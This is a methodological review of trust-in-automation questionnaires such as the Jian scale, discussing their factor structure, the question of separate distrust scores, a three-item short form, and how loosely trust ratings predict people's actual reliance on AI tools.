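George Mason University hosts the HRI Scale Database, in which experts review questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction (HRI). Each questionnaire's score is the percentage of 13 questions that the reviewers answered with yes. The Jian scale scores 46%, and a newer 19-item questionnaire by Moritz Körber, listed as *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, scores 62%.

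| Question about the original publication | Jian | Körber |
|---|---|---|
| Does it define the construct? | No | Yes |
| Do the final items capture that definition? | No | No |
| Does it explain where the items came from? | Yes | Yes |
| Were there ten people for each initial item? | No | No |
| Is there a factor analysis or similar test? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it explain the number of factors? | Yes | Yes |
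| Does it report all the initial items? | Yes | No |
| Does it give statistics for every item? | No | Yes |
| Does it explain which items it dropped? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it list the final items? | Yes | No |
| Is there a second test of the factors? | No | No |
| Does it report reliability? | No | Yes |
| Does it report a test of validity? | No | Yes |
| Total | 6 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

These ratings assess how researchers developed a scale and reported the work, so the Jian scale's 46% is not a measure of how accurately it measures trust. Every question counts equally, so Körber loses as many points for not listing the final items, which are freely available online, as Jian and colleagues do for reporting no test of validity. The Jian scale's rating also covers only the original publication, not later tests of the scale.

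In their written comments, which are more informative than the percentages, the reviewers point out that Jian and colleagues tested words but published statements, without explaining how they got from one to the other. The reviewers also note that the groups behind the 12 statements seem to match the analysis of trust between people, not the one for machines, which would mean that the scale came from the wrong data. But judging by the 1998 report, the captions of the two diagrams were probably just swapped. Its text says, for example, that "fidelity" pairs with "loyalty" for machines but stands alone for people, while the diagrams show the reverse.

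Körber's higher rating doesn't settle which questionnaire to use. His questionnaire is based on a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but its items also ask whether the developers are trustworthy and whether the respondent has used similar systems. Körber added two of the 19 items after finishing the analysis, so the favourable ratings don't apply to them.

### Tests of the finished questionnaire

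Spain, Bustamente and Bliss (2008) carried out the first factor analysis of the completed scale, eight years after its publication. Their paper, *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, reports two factors, one for the favourable statements and one for the unfavourable ones. Scharowski and colleagues later described the factors as independent, but *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* describes them as correlated and adds that the study included no other test of validity.

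Three members of Scharowski's team also found two factors in 2023, in a preliminary study of an AI system that valued property. The model was acceptable only after they removed two items. The AI always performed well, so the study could not show whether scores would fall if the AI performed badly. The researchers also tested a newer trust scale for AI systems that explain their decisions, and it performed well after they dropped one item.

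Scharowski and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In each pair, one system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

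| Video | Trust items | Distrust items |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The scores clearly changed with the systems' behaviour, but this is a minimum requirement. The differences between the videos were so obvious that scores on a questionnaire about intelligence or liking would probably have changed too. The participants also only watched the videos, and had nothing to lose if the car failed to stop.

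The written scenarios in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, by Melanie McGrath and three colleagues, also came in favourable and unfavourable versions. In one scenario, an AI assistant helped people choose a phone plan. In the unfavourable version used in the first study, the assistant had recommended a plan with poor reception. In the second study, it had put sponsored plans at the top of the list without saying so. Trust scores were between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations higher for the favourable versions, a very large difference.

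Other results were less clear. In the first study, trust in the AI did not correlate significantly with people's general readiness to trust other people. Its correlations with their readiness to trust machines were between 0.41 and 0.67 when the AI had performed well, but between −0.09 and 0.15 when it had performed badly. That is plausible, since even someone who generally trusts machines has little reason to trust one that has just performed badly.

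Trust scores strongly predicted whether people intended to follow the AI's advice, even after controlling for which version they had read. McGrath and colleagues regard this as evidence of validity. But the item "I can trust the system" correlated with these intentions at between 0.81 and 0.92, about as strongly as it correlated with the rest of the trust scale (0.84 to 0.91). The results therefore offer little evidence that people distinguished trust from the intention to rely on a system when they answered. They gave both sets of ratings within minutes of each other, about a scenario they had just read.

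### Why ratings may come out too high

Gutzwiller and colleagues found that the scale skews towards positive ratings. This matters most when a researcher interprets a score on its own. If a company reports that its chatbot scored 5.0, above the midpoint of 4, some of that apparent trust may come from the questionnaire's skew.

Reverse-scoring could be one cause. A person with no particular opinion of a translation program will probably answer "not at all" when asked whether it is underhanded or harmful. Reverse-scoring turns each of those answers into a 7, the highest possible trust. If the person gives all five unfavourable statements a 1 and all seven favourable statements a 4, the average is (5 × 7 + 7 × 4) ÷ 12 = 5.25, although the person has said only that the program is moderately trustworthy and not underhanded or harmful.

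The same tendency appears in the video experiment. For the good chatbot, the distrust average of 2.31 becomes 5.69 after reversal, so the average of all 12 items is about 5.04, compared with 4.57 for the trust items alone. For the bad chatbot, these two averages are 2.50 and 2.00. Including the reversed items adds between 0.4 and 0.5 points in all four groups. This increase could be a bias or a correct record of how little people distrusted the systems, which makes the average difficult to interpret.

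### One attitude or two?

In all the factor analyses, two factors fit the answers better than one. But even two factors don't fit very well by the usual standards.

| Study and model | CFI (at least 0.95) | RMSEA (at most 0.06) | SRMR (at most 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, one factor | 0.887 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, two factors | 0.952 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
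| *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, two factors | 0.96 | 0.09 | Not given |

The two-factor model that Scharowski and colleagues prefer has an RMSEA far above their own limit. They emphasise that it meets the other two criteria and fits better than the one-factor model. That is good evidence against the one-factor model, but it doesn't show that the two-factor model is right. Other structures, such as one that allows for the close similarity of "dependable" and "reliable", might fit better.

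The two papers also give opposite advice. Scharowski and colleagues strongly recommend separate scores for trust and distrust instead of a combined one. McGrath and colleagues found the same two factors but continued to average all 12 items, partly because alpha was 0.94. That is a weak reason, because alpha can be high even when a questionnaire covers two unrelated opinions.

People's trust and distrust scores have a raw correlation of −0.70. The reliabilities are 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust, so Spearman's correction for random error changes the correlation to −0.70 ÷ √(0.94 × 0.88) = −0.77. This is far enough from −1 for trust and distrust to count as two constructs by the cut-offs researchers commonly use.

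However, the calculation mixes answers about good and bad systems. The videos pushed trust and distrust in opposite directions, which makes the correlation more negative than it would be among people who had watched the same video. Removing this effect using the published averages and spreads gives a correlation of only about −0.46, or roughly −0.55 after correction for random error. Analysing the answers separately instead of pooling them might therefore have favoured two factors even more strongly.

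So there is probably something besides a single attitude in the answers, but it need not be distrust. All the trust items are favourable statements and all the distrust items are unfavourable ones, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers would affect the two scores differently. Suppose that trust and distrust are perfect opposites, and that this habit accounts for a share h of the consistent variation in each score. The attitude contributes −(1 − h) to their correlation and the habit contributes +h, which gives

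correlation between trust and distrust = 2h − 1

A habit that accounts for 11.5% of the variation would turn a perfect −1 into the observed −0.77. To explain −0.55, it would have to account for about 23%. In the "gavagai" study, a similar tendency accounted for only 5% or 6% among people who read the word as intelligence or personality. At that level, perfect opposites would still correlate at nearly −0.9, so the habit may be only part of the explanation. Some people also misread or overlook unfavourable statements, which would further weaken the correlation.

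Scharowski and colleagues offer separate evidence from emotions. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. Negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply trust reversed, the two correlations in each pair should differ only in sign. But participants also rated their feelings on a scale that ended in "extremely", and people who tend to choose high numbers would do so there too. If that habit added 0.12 to both correlations with positive feelings, the underlying values would be 0.29 and −0.29. An added 0.07 would explain the correlations with negative feelings in the same way. Both amounts are modest, so the emotional pattern doesn't rule out that trust and distrust are a single attitude.

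The average scores in the experiment look very much like measures of a single attitude. Trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbots than for the good ones, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the cars, trust was 2.04 points lower and distrust was 2.05 points higher. If trust and distrust are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other, but these videos changed both.

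A third possible explanation for the two factors is that the items cover different topics. "Deceptive" and "underhanded" concern a system's motives, while "dependable" and "reliable" concern its performance. A chatbot that ranks 50 above 5,000 is unreliable, but few people would call it deceptive. If topic were the main reason for the two factors, "The system has integrity" should belong with the items on deception. In the exploratory analysis by McGrath and colleagues, it grouped with the other favourable statements, which counts against this explanation. The result for "I am wary of the system" was less clear, as it was related to both factors in their first study but fitted better with the unfavourable statements in the second.

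Adding unfavourable statements about a lack of trust, such as "I can't trust the system" and "The system is unreliable", could help explain the second factor. If distrust is more than a lack of trust, these items should group with the original trust items once reverse-scored, but if the wording creates the second factor, they should group with "deceptive" and "underhanded".

### The theoretical case for separate distrust

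Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that wording could explain their result. Researchers have found similar splits in questionnaires about usability and the appearance of websites, and attributed them to wording because no theory predicted two factors. Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust is different because a theory does predict two factors.

The theory comes largely from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that trust and distrust both help people deal with uncertainty. Someone who trusts sets certain bad outcomes aside and is willing to take a risk, while someone who distrusts concentrates on those outcomes and takes precautions. Luhmann also considered distrust more emotional than trust. Later theorists connected trust with hope and confidence, and distrust with fear and cynicism, and pointed out that a lack of hope isn't the same as fear. In support, Scharowski and colleagues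 cite brain imaging that linked trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

If this is right, a person could be high or low on both trust and distrust. The clearest case is someone who has never used a chatbot and so has no basis for either. Suppose a new clerk answers "not at all" to all 12 statements about the invoice tool. The clerk's trust and distrust scores are both 1, but the combined score is (7 × 1 + 5 × 7) ÷ 12 = 3.5. Another clerk, who has used the tool for a year and has serious doubts, could have a trust score of 3.5 and a distrust score of 4.5, which also gives a combined score of 3.5. The office might want to give the first clerk a demonstration and ask the second what went wrong, but it could not tell them apart by their combined scores.

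This is a good argument for reporting two scores but a weaker argument that two attitudes exist, because a "don't know" option would also identify the new clerk.

The example of high trust combined with high distrust is less convincing. Scharowski and colleagues describe a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. These are attitudes to two different tasks, and if a researcher asked about each task separately, a single scale from distrust to trust might describe both attitudes well. Showing that trust and distrust coexist would require a person who both trusts and distrusts the chatbot's references.

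Scharowski and colleagues say that researchers must ultimately rely on theory to decide how many constructs there are, and that their own study doesn't settle the question. But theory alone can't settle it either if an explanation based on wording predicts the same results. They suggest checking whether distrust helps to predict reliance, which would be more persuasive than another factor analysis. For now, researchers have little reason not to report both scores, because readers who believe in a single attitude can easily combine them, but nobody can recover them from a combined average.

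### A three-item version

Twelve questions are too many for a study that asks about trust every few minutes. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore proposes a short form with three items:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

McGrath and colleagues chose the items for the short form by comparing all 12 items on four statistics. Three favoured items that agreed with the rest of the scale, and the fourth favoured items that correlated with the intention to use the AI. This procedure tends to select items that resemble the majority, and seven of the 12 are favourable statements. Unsurprisingly, no distrust item was selected, so researchers cannot use the short form to calculate the separate distrust score that Scharowski and colleagues recommend.

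The short form's alpha was 0.97 in both of the studies that tested it. For three items, this requires an average correlation of

0.97 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.97) = 0.92

Each pair of items therefore shares about 84% of its variation. People answered the three statements almost as if they were one question. By the same reasoning, a single item would have a reliability of about 0.92, so the second and third add very little. McGrath and colleagues plan to test a one-item measure, which seems sensible.

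They tested the short form in two studies with new participants, 182 in one and 180 in the other. In each study, half the participants got the short form and half got the full scale. Everyone read about the assistant that recommends phone plans.

| What differed between the scenarios | Full scale, bad and good | Short form, bad and good |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3.45 and 5.05 | 2.66 and 5.22 |
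| Integrity | 3.19 and 4.79 | 2.92 and 5.30 |

The short form separated the good and bad assistants at least as well as the full scale did. It also predicted people's intentions well, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had selected the items partly for their correlation with the same intention questions.

The loss of "The system has integrity" seems more serious, since a system can perform well and still work against the user. McGrath and colleagues reply that the statistics did not support keeping the item and that the short form detected the dishonest assistant anyway. Their defence is reasonable because, on Mayer's account, integrity is one of the reasons for trusting somebody. A trust score should therefore change when integrity fails, even if no item mentions integrity and the score can't identify it as the cause.

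The scenario weakens this evidence, however, because the dishonest assistant both hid its sponsorship and led the customer to a needlessly expensive plan. People may have marked it down for the bad advice rather than the dishonesty. A better test would describe an assistant that secretly took money from a phone company but still recommended the best plan. If trust fell on the full scale but stayed high on the short form because people still rated the assistant "reliable", researchers who care about honesty would need the longer questionnaire.

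## Whether trust scores match what people do

McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores predicted whether people intended to follow an AI assistant's advice, but nobody in their studies had to act on it. To test whether trust scores predict reliance, researchers must record ratings and behaviour from the same people. In studies that do this, the two usually match only loosely. How much that matters depends on how closely we should expect them to match.

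### Why attitude and behaviour come apart

Suppose each mistake by an invoice tool takes a clerk 20 minutes to fix unless a check catches it first. One clerk thinks the tool gets 1% of invoices wrong, so she expects to lose an average of 12 seconds per invoice by not checking. Another thinks it gets 9% wrong, so he expects to lose 108 seconds. If both only want to save time, each will check an invoice only when the check takes less time than they expect to lose by skipping it.

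| Time a check takes | Clerk who expects 1% errors | Clerk who expects 9% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Checks | Checks |
| 1 minute | Doesn't check | Checks |
| 2 minutes | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |

Each person's opinion of the tool is the same in every row, but people behave differently from one another only when a check takes a minute. In an office where checks take two minutes, trust scores wouldn't predict who checks, however accurate the questionnaire was.

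Workload has a similar effect, because a clerk with 300 invoices waiting can't spare even a minute. Harder work can also raise reliance while lowering trust. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of automated decision aids, notes that people may lean on automation more when a task seems difficult, even if they would do better alone. But the automation also makes more visible errors on difficult problems, which may lower trust.

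Some people rely on a system because they have nothing better. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but used it anyway. One said that AI was "my only option" at 2 AM. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false statements by language models, 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust, but only two reported using the models less. Others may have cut down without mentioning it.

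Accountability also affects whether people check a tool's advice. A clerk who must answer personally for wrong payments has reason to check even a tool she trusts, while one who can blame the software may accept its advice despite distrusting it. People also compare a system's ability with their own. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports an experiment with a simulated warehouse in which people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability.

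### Three measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the system's. If a clerk decides whether to pay or hold 40 invoices and ends up agreeing with the tool on 34, her agreement rate is 85%. Much of this could be coincidence. A clerk who is right 85% of the time and never looks at a tool that is right 90% of the time will still agree with it on about 78% of invoices, if their errors are unrelated. (Both are right on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% and both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%.)

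The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only disagreements. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) divides the number of times people changed their first answer to match the system by the number of times their first answer differed from it. Suppose the clerk answers before seeing the tool's advice, disagrees with it on 10 of the 40 invoices and then adopts its answer on 4 of those. Her switch rate is 40%, although her agreement rate is still 85%.

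Some people would have changed their minds anyway. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, therefore compare switching between two possible answers with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − initial confidence) ÷ 2

Someone with no confidence is guessing and would switch half the time, while someone who is certain would never switch. If the clerk was 20% confident in her first answers, the baseline is 40%, so her 40% switch rate is no evidence that the tool influenced her. If she was 90% confident, the baseline is 5%, and her switch rate is far above it.

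For numerical judgements, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a clerk thinks a repair should cost £400, the tool suggests £600 and she settles on £450, the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the tool suggests £410 and the clerk settles on £420, the weight is 2. If the tool suggests exactly £400, the formula divides by zero.

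### The same trust score, with good and bad reliance

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. Suppose Carol and Dan both have a trust score of 5.5. The tool advises them on 100 invoices and gives correct advice on 80 of them. They can only pay or hold each invoice, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
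|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 of 100 |
| Dan | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 of 100 |

Carol follows the tool's advice 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, while Dan follows it only when it is right. Carol would do better to follow it every time, which would give her 80 correct decisions. But her trust score and agreement rate are identical to Dan's, and both agreement rates match the tool's accuracy, so someone could easily conclude that both clerks are well calibrated.

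Carol's 16 acceptances of wrong advice are over-reliance, and her 16 rejections of right advice are under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) links over-reliance to high trust and under-reliance to low trust. That may hold on average, but Carol has one trust score and does both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, similarly notes that agreement doesn't reveal whether people followed correct or incorrect suggestions. To tell Carol from Dan, the invoice team has to know the right answers and report results for right and wrong advice separately.

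### How weak a correlation should count against a scale

No theory says exactly how closely trust and reliance should correlate, but a rough calculation helps. Suppose trust accounts for a quarter of the differences in reliance between people, and workload, self-confidence and everything else account for the rest. The true correlation is then 0.5. Random error in the measures will make the observed correlation smaller. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, and a switch rate based on five disagreements has a reliability of only 0.40, we should expect

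0.5 × √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.30

With 20 disagreements per person, the reliability of the switch rate would rise to about 0.73 and the expected correlation to about 0.4.

An observed correlation of 0.15 is lower than either figure, but in a study of 30 people the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.22 to 0.48, so the result would provide very little evidence. A correlation of 0.05 among 400 people, with 20 disagreements each, would be much more worrying because its interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.15, far below 0.4. It would be evidence against the scale if those people had something to lose, could freely accept or reject the advice, and could check it with moderate effort. The same correlation among pilots whose employer requires them to use an autopilot would be almost no evidence against the scale.

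The assumption that trust explains a quarter of the variation in reliance is a guess. A researcher who thinks it explains only 4% should expect a correlation of about 0.12 when there are five disagreements, but then can't also recommend a trust questionnaire to predict who will rely on a system.

### What the correlations are

Research on this question began with simulated industrial plants. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control automatically or by hand. Their work helped make trust a standard explanation of why operators use automation. But Patton lists three weak negative correlations between trust and use for their 1992 study (−0.17, −0.18 and −0.23), each based on 18 people. A 1996 study by Bonnie Muir and Moray has two correlations, −0.16 and 0.71, each based on six people. With only six people, even a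 correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true correlation slightly below zero.

These figures compare people with one another. An operator could hand more work to the automation whenever her own trust rose, even if the most trusting operators did not use it the most.

An early version of a review in Patton's dissertation gathers 25 correlations between trust ratings and reliance, which Patton calls dependence, from research on automation. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average about 0.15, so trust accounts for only about 2% of the variance in reliance. The published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also describes the correlation across people as "quite low". For comparison, *Polymorphism of the Oxytocin Receptor Gene Modulates Behavioral and Attitudinal Trust*, a study of trust between people, found a correlation of 0.209 between a questionnaire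 about trusting others and behaviour in a game where players could trust someone with money.

An average correlation of 0.15 is disappointing even against the modest expectation of 0.30. But the average covers very different situations, including studies in which people could hardly avoid using the automation. People who use the same system may also differ little in how much they trust it, which would make any correlation smaller.

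The evidence for trust questionnaires is stronger in experiments that change the system. Patton and Wickens found that more reliable automation raised both trust ratings and reliance, but ratings rose twice as fast. Trust scores may therefore be better for showing that a system has improved than for identifying which users will rely on it.

Patton suggests that where people look might be a better behavioural sign of trust than how often they use the automation. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. The idea is promising but the evidence is thin, because the average comes from three correlations, two from the same 35 people and the third from six. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* examines the same relationship separately for trust in a system's performance,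 process and purpose.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators do four tasks at once in a simulator and complete the Jian scale after each of four trials. The aviators could switch on automation for any task. Their trust scores did not predict whether they switched it on unprompted, whether they switched it on when the simulator prompted them, or how long they left it on.

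Aviators' use of automation depended much more on the task. Out of 68 cases for each task, they switched it on unprompted in 59 for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. This fits the idea that practical demands can outweigh trust, but 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between trust and use. With that sample, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values up to about 0.48.

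### When only one of the two changes

If trust ratings and reliance always changed together, researchers could reasonably use either one. Several experiments suggest that they don't.

Holland and colleagues had people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with help from an automated aid. For half of the 80 people they analysed, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 images. For the other half, it fell from 100% to 50%. Switch rates followed the aid's accuracy, rising by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 images in the first group and falling by about 3 in the second. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Participants also rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated detection system" every ten images, and these ratings did not change significantly in either group.

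The trust item may still have worked, even though behaviour changed and trust ratings did not. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. As the aid improved, participants were more often wrong when it disagreed with them, so they might have switched more often without noticing that the aid had improved. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge even their own performance.

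*Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, found that drivers relied more on a tool's estimates when they perceived them as accurate, even with trust held constant, while trust had no significant effect. Different ways of presenting the tool's uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with a language model, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The average donation was £25.80 after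 talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

The result is weaker evidence against trust ratings than it seems, because the model and the human advisers suggested similar amounts. Maier and colleagues point out that when advisers named an amount, the average was £36.70 for the model and £35.90 for the humans, so people could give similar sums even if they followed their advisers to very different degrees. The researchers had asked for an initial preference before each conversation, so the weight of advice (how far people moved from that preference toward the suggested amount) would be a more direct test, at least where an adviser named an amount.

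Jones and colleagues varied the quality of the advice. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

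| Model's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its fifth answer | Rated likelihood of following its advice in real life (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

Ratings and behaviour put the three models in the same order, but 61% still followed a model that had been wrong four times running. We can't measure the gap between the rating and the percentage, because nobody knows what switch rate a rating of 2.5 implies. The fifth question was also among those students felt least sure about, so the chance baseline was about 40%. When Jones and colleagues instead used questions that people had answered correctly and confidently, the always-wrong model persuaded only 21%, compared with 67% for the always-right one.

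Those figures are for people who received feedback. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded 48% of people and the always-right model 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. People's ratings of how persuasive and how deceptive the model was still depended on its accuracy, so they had apparently noticed something that did not affect what they did.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in an AI system and agreement with its advice, well above Patton's average. But it also reports negative correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups that saw different explanations. These results are compatible only if differences between the groups account for more than half of the variation in both trust and agreement, or for even more of one of them. An error in the sign or the coding seems likelier, so it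 would be unwise to rely on the 0.425 until someone has checked it.

A later paper, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same figures but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust. The new name makes a positive correlation with behaviour sound more natural, but the respondents' answers are the same.

### Behaviour is not a gold standard

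Defenders of questionnaires could reply that this evidence counts against them only if behaviour is the better measure of trust. If trust is an attitude, a mismatch between scores and behaviour may show only that behaviour is a poor measure of it.

People can rely on a system because they are lazy or because they can't stop using it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about using generative AI, describes one questionnaire that distinguishes thoughtless use from reflective, cautious and collaborative use. Another measures dependency, including preoccupation with AI and withdrawal when it isn't available. A thoughtless user and a dependent one might both accept every answer without trusting the system much.

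Arguments can also change people's answers without affecting their trust. Jones and colleagues report persuasion rates of 83% for language models and 65% for human advisers, and describe this as a difference in trust. But the models used mathematics in 59% of those conversations and the humans in 13%, and a person who follows a correct proof doesn't need to trust whoever supplied it. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by giving some people the adviser's answer without any discussion. Among those who also got feedback, 25% adopted the answers of an adviser that had always been right, and 6% adopted those of one that had always been wrong. Answers without discussion are probably a better test of trust in the adviser than conversations are.

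Each measure has a weakness. The agreement rate includes cases where the person and the tool reached the same answer independently. The switch rate depends on how sure people were to begin with, and may rest on very few decisions. A clerk who initially disagrees with the tool four times, for example, can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The weight of advice gives the same score to someone who averages two estimates as a sensible rule of thumb and someone who half trusts the adviser. Records of real conversations don't solve the problem either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users say next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

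Behavioural measures don't always agree with each other. In the Army study, the type of task predicted aviators' unprompted use of automation but not their responses to prompts, while workload predicted their responses to prompts. The aviators also used automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% accurate. If use measured trust directly, this would mean that accuracy made little or no difference to their trust.

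This reply could excuse any weak correlation unless researchers say in advance which behaviour should follow from trust, and under what conditions. The invoice team might predict that trust scores will correlate with leaving flags unchecked when a check takes one minute, but not when it takes ten seconds or two minutes. If the team found the same weak correlation at all three durations, it would be much harder to explain it by the time a check takes.

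### Stated intentions and imagined situations

Many studies ask people what they would do instead of observing them. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, for instance, asks how likely participants would be to use an adviser again, and treats the answer as a sign of continued reliance. *When To Seek Help* (2024) measures trust and reliance by survey and fits a line through the two sets of answers:

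reliance rating = 0.63 × trust rating + 3.27

The line shows that people who gave higher trust ratings also gave higher reliance ratings. Some of that relation may come from response habits, overlapping wording, or a wish to be consistent with an earlier answer. These influences are much less likely to make a clerk skip a check, so predicting unchecked flags is a harder test for a trust questionnaire than predicting stated intentions.

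People can also sincerely misjudge what they will do. A clerk may intend to check every large invoice but skip some in a week when two colleagues are unexpectedly ill. Asking about intentions is still useful when a real test would be dangerous, or when the system does not exist yet and there is no behaviour to observe.

Readers of written scenarios, or vignettes, lack the vulnerability that trust requires. Someone who reads about an assistant that recommends a bad phone plan can predict how they would feel as the customer, but will not have to pay for the plan. The scenario also tells them that the plan is bad, whereas a real customer would have to notice this themselves, perhaps months later. Ratings of good and bad systems may therefore differ more in scenarios than in use.

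Recording behaviour doesn't automatically solve this. The students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues received course credit and had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer, so some may have followed the model more readily than they would with their own money at stake. Holland and colleagues paid participants 4 Canadian dollars, plus 2 more for accuracy above 70%. This gave them a reason to care, but they were still far less vulnerable than a pilot or a patient.

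The invoice team could test how much the missing stakes matter. Clerks would rate their trust after reading a description of the tool, and again after a month of using it on payments they were responsible for. Over the following month, the team would count the flags that clerks didn't check. If the first rating predicted this count nearly as well as the second, the team could use descriptions to compare early designs. If only the second rating predicted it, the team could learn little from ratings of a description about how clerks would use the finished tool.

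## Asking people whether they understand an AI system

The invoice team added explanations so that clerks could follow the tool's decisions, but it asked them only about trust. It could also have asked them to rate the statement "I understand how the system works", which looks as suitable for measuring understanding as "I can trust the system" does for measuring trust. Clerks can report their own trust better than anyone else can, because trust is an attitude, but they can believe they understand the tool when they are wrong about how it works.

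### What "I understand" could mean

Suppose the tool follows two rules. It flags an invoice if the amount is more than twice the supplier's average for the past year, or if the supplier's bank details have changed. It doesn't check whether anybody ordered the goods. The table lists five things that could lead a clerk to agree that she understands the tool. For each one, it describes a clerk who has it but lacks most of the others.

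| What the rating reflects | A clerk who would agree |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | He finds the tool straightforward, but wrongly believes that it flags all large invoices |
| Satisfaction with an explanation | She likes the clear note beside each flag, and has never wondered why other invoices get no flag |
| Ability to predict the output | After 500 invoices he can guess which ones the tool will flag, but can't say when it is wrong |
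| Ability to spot errors | She knows the suppliers so well that she recognises a mistaken flag at once, but never sees one coming |
| General knowledge of AI | He took a course on machine learning and started using this tool yesterday |

The team can test the last three, because questions about them have right answers. For the first two, it has to rely largely on what clerks report.

Respondents may also take "how the system works" to mean how to operate it. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, English speakers use "How does this work?" to ask about a mechanism and also about how to operate something. Someone who asks it while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A clerk may therefore agree that she understands how the system works because she knows which button dismisses a flag.

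### What rose when a language model explained the charts

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used almost the same item in an experiment. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind specialists use to explain a model's predictions. One was a photograph of a circuit board, with colours marking the areas that had led a model to suspect a defect. Everyone saw the charts both with and without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated two statements each time on a five-point format.

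| | Chart alone | Chart with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the results were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check. It is less clear what people had understood. The text about the circuit board explained what the colours meant and noted that they showed where the model had found something unusual, but not why. A reader could learn a lot about the picture this way but very little about how the model recognises a defect. Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the model's verdict on another board.

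Truss and colleagues also examined whether understanding accounted for the rise in trust. Ratings of understanding rose by 0.351 points on average, and each extra point was associated with 0.682 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.239, nearly all of the 0.255-point rise in trust. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that understanding caused the rise, because they measured understanding but didn't vary it separately.

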